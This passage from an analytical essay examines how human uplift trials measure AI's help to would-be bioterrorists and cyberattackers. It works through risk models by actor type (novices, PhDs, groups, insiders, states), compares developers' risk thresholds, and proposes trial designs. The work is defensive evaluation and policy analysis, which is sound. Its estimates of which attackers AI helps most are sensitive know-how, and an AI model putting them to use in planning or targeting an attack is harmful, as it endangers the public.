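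Attackers also have to choose to use AI, whereas researchers assign it to participants. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that attackers' choices depend on whether AI is easy to use, cuts their costs, and helps them reach more targets and get past defences. Language models could write convincing scam emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year. Scammers may not have been limited by their ability to write emails. Some may even prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them. These figures are old, and attackers have since adopted AI agents, so slow adoption may explain part of the pattern. A trial that scored the quality of scam emails would still have poorly predicted the number of victims in 2023.

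### Obstacles that a study removes

A study that removes an obstacle, for example by supplying a laboratory, can overstate or understate the gain for someone who still faces it, as the example of a project with several stages showed. Let q₀ and q₁ be the success rates in the study without and with AI, and let f₀ and f₁ be an attacker's chances of overcoming the missing obstacle without and with AI. If the two parts are independent:

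- gain in the study = q₁ − q₀
- gain for the attacker = f₁ × q₁ − f₀ × q₀

The study overstates the percentage-point gain whenever q₁ × (1 − f₁) is greater than q₀ × (1 − f₀). Each side is the share of people who could do the tested work but would fail at the missing obstacle. The study's estimate is therefore too high if AI makes that group larger, by teaching people things they have no means to use, and too low if AI makes it smaller.

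In this invented example, AI always raises success in the study from 6% to 12%, a gain of 6 points.

| What AI does about the missing obstacle | Chance of overcoming it | Attacker's success | Attacker's gain in points | The study's figure of 6 points is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% → 5% | 0.3% → 0.6% | +0.3 | Far too high |
| Doubles the chance of overcoming it | 5% → 10% | 0.3% → 1.2% | +0.9 | Too high |
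| Almost removes it | 5% → 90% | 0.3% → 10.8% | +10.5 | Too low |

The risk ratio in the study is 2. Multiplying it by f₁/f₀ gives the attacker's ratio, which is 2, 4 and 36 in the three rows.

A study that finds no uplift understates the gain if AI helps people overcome an obstacle the study removed. Suppose 6% of people succeed in a laboratory like the one Active Site supplied, with or without AI, but AI raises an attacker's chance of getting such a laboratory from 5% to 30%. The attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 0.3% to 1.8%, even though the trial found no uplift. Without evidence on f₁, it isn't safe to assume that a study that supplies ample resources gives an upper limit on uplift.

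Actors with more resources than the participants will succeed more often than the participants did. A company of skilled hackers can buy tools that a trial withheld, and a professional biologist can repeat a failed experiment after the trial would have ended. AI may help these actors more than it helped the participants, because they have the means to act on its advice, or less, because they could have paid someone else for that advice.

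### Adding up the risk

Even a perfect estimate of uplift is only one part of an estimate of risk. For each type of actor, the added risk is:

number of actors × chance that they try × change in their chance of success × harm if they succeed

Adding the results for all types gives the total. This version assumes that AI changes only the chance of success. If AI also encourages more people to try, or lets them do more damage, the calculation has to compare the whole product with AI to the whole product without it.

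In a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti made this kind of calculation for one scenario, in which one to five people use an engineered virus to start an epidemic. Righetti imagined a future AI system that raises science graduates' chance of making a known virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points and also helps attackers plan. The table shows Righetti's rounded assumptions and the annual chance of an attack obtained by multiplying them. Arrows show the change from no such AI to the imagined system.

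| | Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | People with a science or technology degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

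PhDs make up less than 0.1% of these people but account for about three quarters of the risk without the AI system. They account for only about an eighth of the risk the system adds, while people with ordinary science degrees account for two thirds.

In Righetti's model, the number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than PhDs are. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. About half of the added risk from science graduates comes from assuming that twice as many of them would try if they knew AI could help, which no uplift trial measures.

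These figures are for a hypothetical AI system, and their ranges are very wide. With the system, Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates of 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it, but they had seen Righetti's reasoning first.

The chance that someone will try is particularly hard to estimate, because attempts are extremely rare and the police don't publicise every plot. For one toxin, some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the US intending to use it was more than 30 times the number of public incidents. An error of that size would matter more than most disagreements about uplift.

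### How cyber risk models divide AI's effect

Cybercrime is much more common than bioterrorism, so there is more data for a calculation of this kind. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly economic damage:

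damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers call an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift" and an increase in the number of attempts "volume uplift". Both are relative to a world in which attackers have no AI or get negligible help from it. Trials like RAND's measure something close to efficacy uplift but don't measure volume uplift.

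Murray and colleagues divide AI's effect among the four terms by comparing the logarithms of the changes. In a hypothetical case, AI doubles the number of actors, leaves attempts per actor unchanged, raises the chance of success by 50% and increases the damage per attack by 20%. Total damage is then 3.6 times as high (2 × 1 × 1.5 × 1.2). The number of actors accounts for log 2 / log 3.6, or 54%, of the increase, the chance of success for 32% and damage per attack for 14%. A trial that measured only the rise in the chance of success would miss most of the added harm.

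In the actual models, no single term was the main driver across all nine scenarios, and attempts per actor was not the main driver in any of them. Amateur phishing showed the largest increase in damage, but otherwise there was no clear link between an attacker's capability and the increase. AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected it to help, so this isn't evidence that AI helps with most kinds of attack.

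The evidence behind the comparison is also limited. Nine human experts estimated AI's effects in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by organised criminals. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the ransomware scenario, the model's estimates of success rates were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

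In the espionage scenario, the models estimated that the AI of autumn 2025 would reduce the damage done by states. The language model predicted that AI tools would get in the way of skilled operators and sometimes mislead them. But its ranges were also narrower than those in the comparison without AI, which lowered the average even where it predicted little change. The lower estimate is therefore weak evidence that AI hindered states.

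There is also some reason to doubt the phishing result. The language model predicted large gains from personalised emails and research on victims, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda had argued that content was a small part of a phishing operation, which also needs infrastructure and expertise. Neither work includes a trial that could settle this. AI has also improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so the models' estimates for an AI that can reliably do every task in their two benchmarks may now be more relevant. Those estimates were significantly higher overall.

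Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models handle attacks that don't yet happen poorly. If no amateurs attack a certain kind of industrial plant without AI, the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any amount still gives zero. Someone has to guess directly how many amateurs would start. The models are therefore least useful for the poorly resourced actors whom AI might newly enable. The models also leave out how defenders would respond.

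### Whether to worry first about experts or novices

People who study biological risk disagree about whose uplift matters most. Some focus on experts, who know what to ask and can judge the answers, and so should be able to use a new capability sooner than novices. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, AI may have been helping experts for years. Past attackers have also tended to be trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was an anthrax researcher. Righetti cites an estimate that Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, yet its biological attacks failed. AI may be most helpful to people who are partly qualified and stuck on a particular problem.

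Others prioritize novices because there are so many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach, and that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if it were widely available. But Righetti notes that most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and that many would not want a weapon that could spread to their own side.

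The argument from numbers is easy to work through. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. Among 300 million Americans, that is 300 people. Among 200,000 biology PhDs, it is 0.2. If success by either would do the same harm, the two groups add equal risk when:

300 × novices' gain = 0.2 × experts' gain

To add as much risk, the experts' gain in percentage points must therefore be 1,500 times the novices' gain. If AI raised novices' chance of success by 0.01 points, experts would have to gain 15 points. If novices gained 0.1 points, experts would have to gain 150, which is impossible. No trial could rule out gains that small among novices, so on these assumptions a null result in a trial of a few hundred people would offer little reassurance.

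The assumption of equal intent is doubtful, though. Righetti assumes that, before AI helps, biology PhDs are 10 times as likely to attempt an attack as people with science degrees and 30 times as likely as everyone else. The PhDs are more aware that such an attack is possible, and someone who expects to succeed within months is more likely to start than someone who expects to fail after a year. With a 30-fold difference in intent, the ratio of 1,500 falls to 50. But AI could also raise novices' intent by improving their chances of success.

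Equal harm per success is also an assumption. An expert might choose a more effective method or recover better from mistakes. If an expert's success did ten times as much harm on average, the ratio would fall again, from 50 to 5. Righetti assumes the same harm for every type of actor but suggests that future work distinguish between them. Nobody has measured the difference, and it may not be possible to.

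The example also treats everyone as acting alone, but in a group, one trained member can guide the rest. At the example's rate, about one American in 1,500 has a biology PhD, so a random group of ten people would include a biology PhD holder less than 1% of the time, and a random group of 1,000 nearly half the time. Real groups recruit deliberately, so their chances are probably better. An AI that can stand in for an expert therefore helps lone actors and small groups most, since a large organisation may already have the expert it needs.

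Which actors add the most risk also depends on how much AI favours novices. If AI multiplied everyone's chance of success by the same amount and changed nothing else, each type of actor would contribute the same share of the added risk as of the existing risk. With Righetti's starting figures, PhDs would then add much more risk than everyone else. If AI doubled the PhDs' success rate, it would have to almost quadruple everyone else's for the two groups to add equal risk. In Righetti's scenario, science graduates dominate the added risk because the imagined system multiplies their laboratory success by 11. The Active Site trial found no increase of that kind with the models of mid-2025.

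Both sides can therefore be right about different stages of AI development. Experts may add more risk while using AI still takes skill, and novices may add more once it doesn't. But in biology, no trial has established that experts benefit first. In cyber, where RAND's agents solved whole challenges with almost no guidance, the second stage may follow soon after the first.

### How the number of steps favours different actors

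Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a more general model of a biological attack or accident as a chain of steps that an actor must complete. In the model, the chance of success at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

A simplified example shows why the number of steps in the chain matters. There are 10 strong actors, each with a 90% chance of passing each step, and 10,000 weak actors, each with a 30% chance. Every actor tries once, and the steps are independent.

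| Number of steps | Expected successes among strong actors | Expected successes among weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.3 | 10,000 × 0.3⁸ = 0.7 |
| 6 | 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 | 10,000 × 0.3⁶ = 7.3 |
| 4 | 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6 | 10,000 × 0.3⁴ = 81 |

When the chain is long, most successes come from the strong actors, although weak ones outnumber them a thousand to one. Removing four of the eight steps increases the strong actors' expected successes by about half and the weak actors' more than a hundredfold. Sandberg and Nelson also found that weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. So an AI that does whole steps for its user could change which actors are most dangerous as well as how many succeed.

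The result depends on which steps disappear. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors most. If four steps remain, and weak actors have a 30% chance of completing each of three but only a 0.1% chance of completing the last, their expected successes fall from 81 to about 0.3. Trials of written planning mostly measure help with information, so they would not detect this if the hardest step for weak actors is laboratory work or getting equipment.

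### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares separates four types of actor and recommends measuring uplift for different users instead of applying one result to everyone.

According to the review, AI mainly gives lone actors information and help with problems, but lack of expertise and difficulty with physical work still hold them back. In most published trials of novices, each participant also works without human help, but the trials supply money, materials or a workplace. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions.

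Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, which helps them turn information into action. Trials of people working alone can be a poor guide to what AI adds to a group, even when every member resembles the participants. Suppose AI raises each person's chance of success from 5% to 10%, and a group needs only one member to succeed. If members' attempts are independent, a group of ten would go from 40% to 65%, a gain of 25 points compared with 5 for one person. A group of 50 would gain only 7 points, from 92% to 99%, because it was already likely to succeed without AI.

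Attempts within a group are rarely independent, since members share the same teachers, equipment and mistakes. Members can also correct each other, which the example ignores. Romero-Severson and colleagues call for studies of uplift in groups for threat models that involve groups. Such studies would need different rules from trials of individuals. McCaslin and colleagues treat help between participants who know each other as a form of cheating, but in a study of groups that help would be part of what researchers want to measure.

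Insiders are people who already have authorised access to a laboratory or network. Chan and colleagues consider them a distinct risk because they can bypass identity checks and monitoring, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective. They also already have many of the facilities that trials supply. The results of a laboratory trial of trained biologists, if someone ran one, would therefore need less adjustment for insiders than for anyone else. But an insider would have to hide the work from colleagues who understand it, which the trial's participants would have no reason to do.

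States and groups with similar resources may gain less from AI in relative terms because they can already do much without it. But Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when an actor can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced facilities. Suppose AI raises a state programme's chance of completing a weapon from 60% to 66%, and a lone actor's from 0.01% to 0.1%. The risk ratio is 1.1 for the state and 10 for the lone actor, but the state gains 6 percentage points and the lone actor gains 0.09. It would take about 67 such lone actors to add as many expected successes as the one state programme.

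A state that completes a weapon may not use it, because it may fear retaliation in a way that a lone attacker doesn't. That lowers the state's contribution to the risk sum, but not to zero, because weapons programmes can also have accidents. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the risk from state biological weapons programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. An AI that made such a programme larger or faster could therefore raise the risk even if the government never intended to attack.

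Trials can provide very little evidence about how much AI helps the actors with the most resources, such as states. Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic uplift study of a top state's hackers attacking espionage targets. Trials of professionals can show whether AI still helps highly skilled people, but the largest published ones gave participants days to work, while a state can give its specialists years.

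## How developers and evaluators set the baseline

Developers have to decide which of these actors to plan for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues quote a condition from those commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." An uplift trial can help with that assessment only if its participants resemble the people the threshold is about. Developers usually describe those people in a few words, and the descriptions differ between companies.

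### Whose uplift counts

Anthropic's latest policy as of 2 December 2026 took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned about help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. For novel weapons, it is concerned about help to "a well-resourced team", such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities.

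In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", and in May 2026 it revised its novel-weapons threshold to more closely fit the threat it had in mind. A trial takes months to plan, so the threshold it was meant to inform may have changed by the time the results are ready.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", as quoted in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Many readers would picture someone less capable, with no background at all. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a new framework, so the definition may soon change.

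The table's entries for Amazon, Google DeepMind and Meta are the cyber thresholds in force in January 2026, as listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

| Developer and threshold | Date of wording | Actor of concern | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated |
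| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | July 2026 | "a well-resourced team" | For example, a world with only the best AI of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High, chemical and biological | April 2025 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | April 2025 | None; the AI works largely alone | Not stated |
| Amazon, cyber | January 2026 | "a moderately skilled actor" | Other public research or tools |
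| Google DeepMind, cyber | January 2026 | None; "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Meta, cyber, first of three outcomes | January 2026 | None; "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected company network | Not stated |

A recent graduate could fit several of these descriptions. Amazon's example of a moderately skilled actor is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks, while Anthropic's example of a basic background is a degree. The companies are describing different fields, but anyone who read only a summary would picture quite different people from these labels. Anthropic doesn't say that the degree must be in a relevant subject, so a civil engineer who last studied biology at school might count.

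Thresholds that don't mention a user are even harder to connect with a human trial. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A trial of novices could not have established that Astra met the threshold, because the threshold is about what the model does.

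The cyber thresholds that mention a user mostly describe someone with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, although these hackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception because its highest level also covers help to "a well-resourced and expert actor" against well-defended targets.

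### How one result can lead to different decisions

Suppose a trial finds that people with no security training break into a practice copy of a company network 10% of the time with a search engine and 25% of the time with a chatbot's advice. They use only known weaknesses, and they do the work themselves.

Four companies would judge the same 15-point gain in the trial by different criteria. If Microsoft thought the break-ins would be disruptive enough, it might conclude that the model had reached its High level, which covers "meaningful uplift" to people of low to medium skill. Amazon would probably not consider its threshold crossed, because nobody discovered a new vulnerability, and neither would Meta, because the attack was not automated. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

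Limits on participants' education could cause a similar disagreement in biology. Suppose AI raises success rates by 6 percentage points among people who have taken one college course and by 12 points among biology graduates, and two developers both require a gain of 10 points before they act. A developer that excluded graduates, as Amazon did in its four-domain study, would find too little uplift to act, while one that recruited people with degrees, as Anthropic did, would find enough.

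Uplift also depends on the size of the attack. Gupta and colleagues limited their scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model could help people plan the smaller attack without making the larger one more feasible.

Companies also respond differently to unclear evidence. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the study demonstrated it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. In *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report from the same year, OpenAI treated its new product as High risk in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

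These approaches can lead to opposite decisions from the same data. Suppose a trial has 100 people per group, and 20% of controls and 24% of the AI group succeed. The gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7.5 to +15.5. Because the interval extends both below and above 10 points, the trial neither proves nor rules out a 10-point gain. A developer that requires proof of such a gain before acting would do nothing, while one that needs to rule it out would add safeguards.

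The choice also affects how large a trial developers will want to run. If they must add safeguards only when a trial proves uplift, they have reason to keep it small, because a small trial will seldom prove anything. They need a larger trial to avoid adding safeguards if the rule requires them unless uplift is ruled out. In the example, if the true gain is 4 points, a developer would need about 750 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 10. Few developers are likely to run a trial that big, so in practice the stricter approach means adding safeguards based on benchmarks and expert opinion.

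Even companies with the same approach may disagree about how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers describe the uplift they worry about as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and must decide for themselves what those words mean. It suggests that the industry try to agree on a definition.

### What developers should disclose

Some of these differences would matter less if every report clearly described its participants and comparison condition. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to state the tools, skills and resources an attack would require, and where the attacker falls on a range from novices to the organised groups behind long-running intrusions. A useful statement might describe a person with a laptop, $500 to spend on AI, a month of free evenings, access to any public model and no security training. Someone planning a trial could recruit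 and equip participants from that description, but not from the word "novice" alone.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on managing the misuse of advanced models recommends that evaluations mimic how people are expected to use a model, according to Gupta and colleagues. For misuse, that has to mean how an attacker would use it, which may not be typical. If attackers would use an agent for a month, a trial in which volunteers chat with a model for an afternoon doesn't follow the advice, even if most customers use the model that way.

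STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is more detailed. Its main checklist is for benchmarks in chemistry and biology, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. When a developer compares a model's score with people's, the standard calls for the report to include:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them
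- how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's
- how the developer elicited their performance, which would naturally cover their time, tools and incentives

A developer that makes no comparison with people should explain why and offer another reference point. Developers should also report the exact model version, which safeguards were active during testing, and what results would have shown that the model had or lacked a dangerous ability.

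McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often leave out basic details of their methods. Some describe a model as better than the average human without specifying who those humans are. Others report a low score without clarifying whether the model lacked the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or safeguards blocked the answer. Gupta and colleagues add that no report has met all of STREAM's criteria.

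The Future of Life Institute summarized Anthropic's 2025 trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon. The summary includes the group sizes, the time limit, the control group's resources and the firm that graded the plans, Deloitte, but not the participants' education. Readers therefore can't tell whether the participants had "basic technical backgrounds", which they need to know to compare the result with Anthropic's threshold.

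Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. But revealing how many biology courses the participants had taken or how long they worked rarely poses much danger. STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still have tested the wrong people.

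### Recruiting to match a threat model

A trial is easier to interpret if its designers first describe the attacker and then recruit participants who match. Gupta and colleagues did this with education limits and budgets, and also gave each participant a character to play. Each character had a life history, motives and a path to extremism, so that participants would make choices from that person's point of view.

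Role-play may make the plans more realistic, but it can't give participants an attacker's motivation. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND paper that identifies recruitment, realism and statistical power as major problems for trials of people working with AI. Solving one tends to make the others worse. A longer and more realistic task attracts fewer volunteers and costs more per person, so the sample shrinks.

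Screening adds to the cost. Only about a quarter of the people who registered for the Amazon study took part. A closely matched sample is also less useful to anyone with a different threat model. If Amazon recruits people who have not finished a degree, Anthropic can't use the result to judge what graduates would gain.

### Testing several skill levels and budgets

Including several skill levels in one trial would largely solve that last problem. Researchers could report the gain separately for people with no relevant education, graduates and PhDs, and each company could look up the result for the group it was concerned about. Researchers could also find out which skill level gains the most.

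The main objection is cost. Eighty people per group is enough to detect a rise in success from 20% to 40%. At that size, testing three skill levels would require six groups, or 480 people, about three times as many as Active Site recruited. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the larger trial would cost about $6 million, though the true figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed. Even a trial of that size would be too small to compare the skill levels reliably with each other. Finding one task for everyone is also difficult, since a task hard enough to challenge PhDs may defeat every beginner.

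Varying the facilities or budget would address a larger gap in the evidence. If researchers randomly assigned resources as well as AI, they could calculate:

effect of resources on uplift = gain from AI with ample resources − gain from AI with limited resources

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20% among people with ample resources and from 2% to 4% among people with limited ones. The gains are 10 and 2 points, so they differ by 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 380 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,500 in all. At Active Site's average cost per participant, the study would cost nearly $19 million.

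Few funders would pay that much for a laboratory trial, but a cyber version could be far cheaper. Participants could attack the same practice network with different AI spending limits. This would show how far money can replace skill, at least when the target has no defenders. It would not show how AI affects someone's chance of finding a laboratory.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Choosing the rule before the trial takes little effort and stops developers from adjusting it to suit the result. For example, in Anthropic's trial with Claude Mythos Preview, the model's result crossed the company's original threshold for critical failures but not the one that replaced it. Anthropic may have been right that the old threshold was too easy to reach, but outsiders would have had more confidence in the change if Anthropic had made it before the trial and published its reasons.

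Under STREAM's checklist, developers should state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. Righetti writes in a post for METR that predictions registered before the Active Site trial were a useful reference point. Without them, people could have claimed afterwards that they had expected novices to fail.

Anthropic says in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing so quickly. It therefore relies on written arguments about risk, some of which outside reviewers assess. The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, since a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

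This is a fair objection to letting one number decide everything, but a developer can still fix the rule for a particular trial. It can commit to treating a 10-point gain as strong evidence of danger, then explain publicly if other evidence leads it to a different decision. It would also help to build a margin of safety into thresholds, as Raman and colleagues recommend. A developer that considers a 15-point gain intolerable and knows its trial could easily be off by 5 points should act on a gain of 10.

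### Running trials between releases

Righetti notes that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. He thinks a trial for every release would be unrealistic, so he proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, each testing several models, to check whether the benchmarks used at each release are still a good guide.

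Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million. Righetti points out that good benchmarks are also expensive, putting the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Models now overtake experts on most benchmarks within months. He considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a large study, a greater obstacle than money. AI companies could pool their contributions, or government institutes could run the trials.

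The delay is a more serious problem. Suppose trials start every January and July, and each takes six months from the first session to published results. A model released in February would have to wait for the July trial, so its results would appear about 11 months after release. By then, many people would have used it, and an open-weight model might have caught up.

Righetti accepts trial results that arrive after a model's release only if the developer can reverse its decisions. If a trial shows that a closed model is too helpful, its developer can strengthen the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. For open-weight models, the trial would have to come before the release, so developers would have to either wait or rely on results for a similar model.

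He also suggests a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining and new models are added as companies release them. This would shorten the wait but leave fewer people per model. If 150 people joined every six months and researchers divided them equally between four models and a control group, each group would have 30 people. That is enough to detect a dramatic change, but not to rule out a doubling of a low success rate.

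Whenever a trial is run, safeguards need to be ready before the results arrive. Filters for dangerous questions probably take months to develop, so Righetti advises companies to build them early and decide in advance which results would require stronger ones. A company that waited until a trial found uplift would add the development time to the time already spent on the trial.

### Starting trials with experts

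Righetti argues for piloting expert trials now, partly because the methods will take several attempts to get right. Existing trials don't match Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which is another reason to run pilots now. Most of Anthropic's expert trials have tested individual biologists with and without Claude, not teams using AI in place of a leading specialist.

To test whether AI can "functionally substitute for" a specialist, researchers would need to include teams that work with a specialist instead of AI. Suppose teams of recent PhDs score 30 out of 100 on a harmless research problem unaided, 50 with AI, and 70 with a leading specialist. A trial without the specialists would show a gain of 20 points, a ratio of about 1.7. Including them would show that AI closed only half the gap between unaided teams and teams with a specialist. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise came fairly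 close to this design, but every team had the model.

Such a trial would be hard to staff. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of specialists of the relevant kind. If there were 300, a trial with 20 specialist-led teams would need about 7% of them, and most would have little reason to give up weeks of work. The trial would also face the other difficulties Righetti expects, such as defining success when the research is new. Nobody appears to have published a cost for one, and Active Site's $1.9 million trial is a poor guide because its novices worked on standard procedures.
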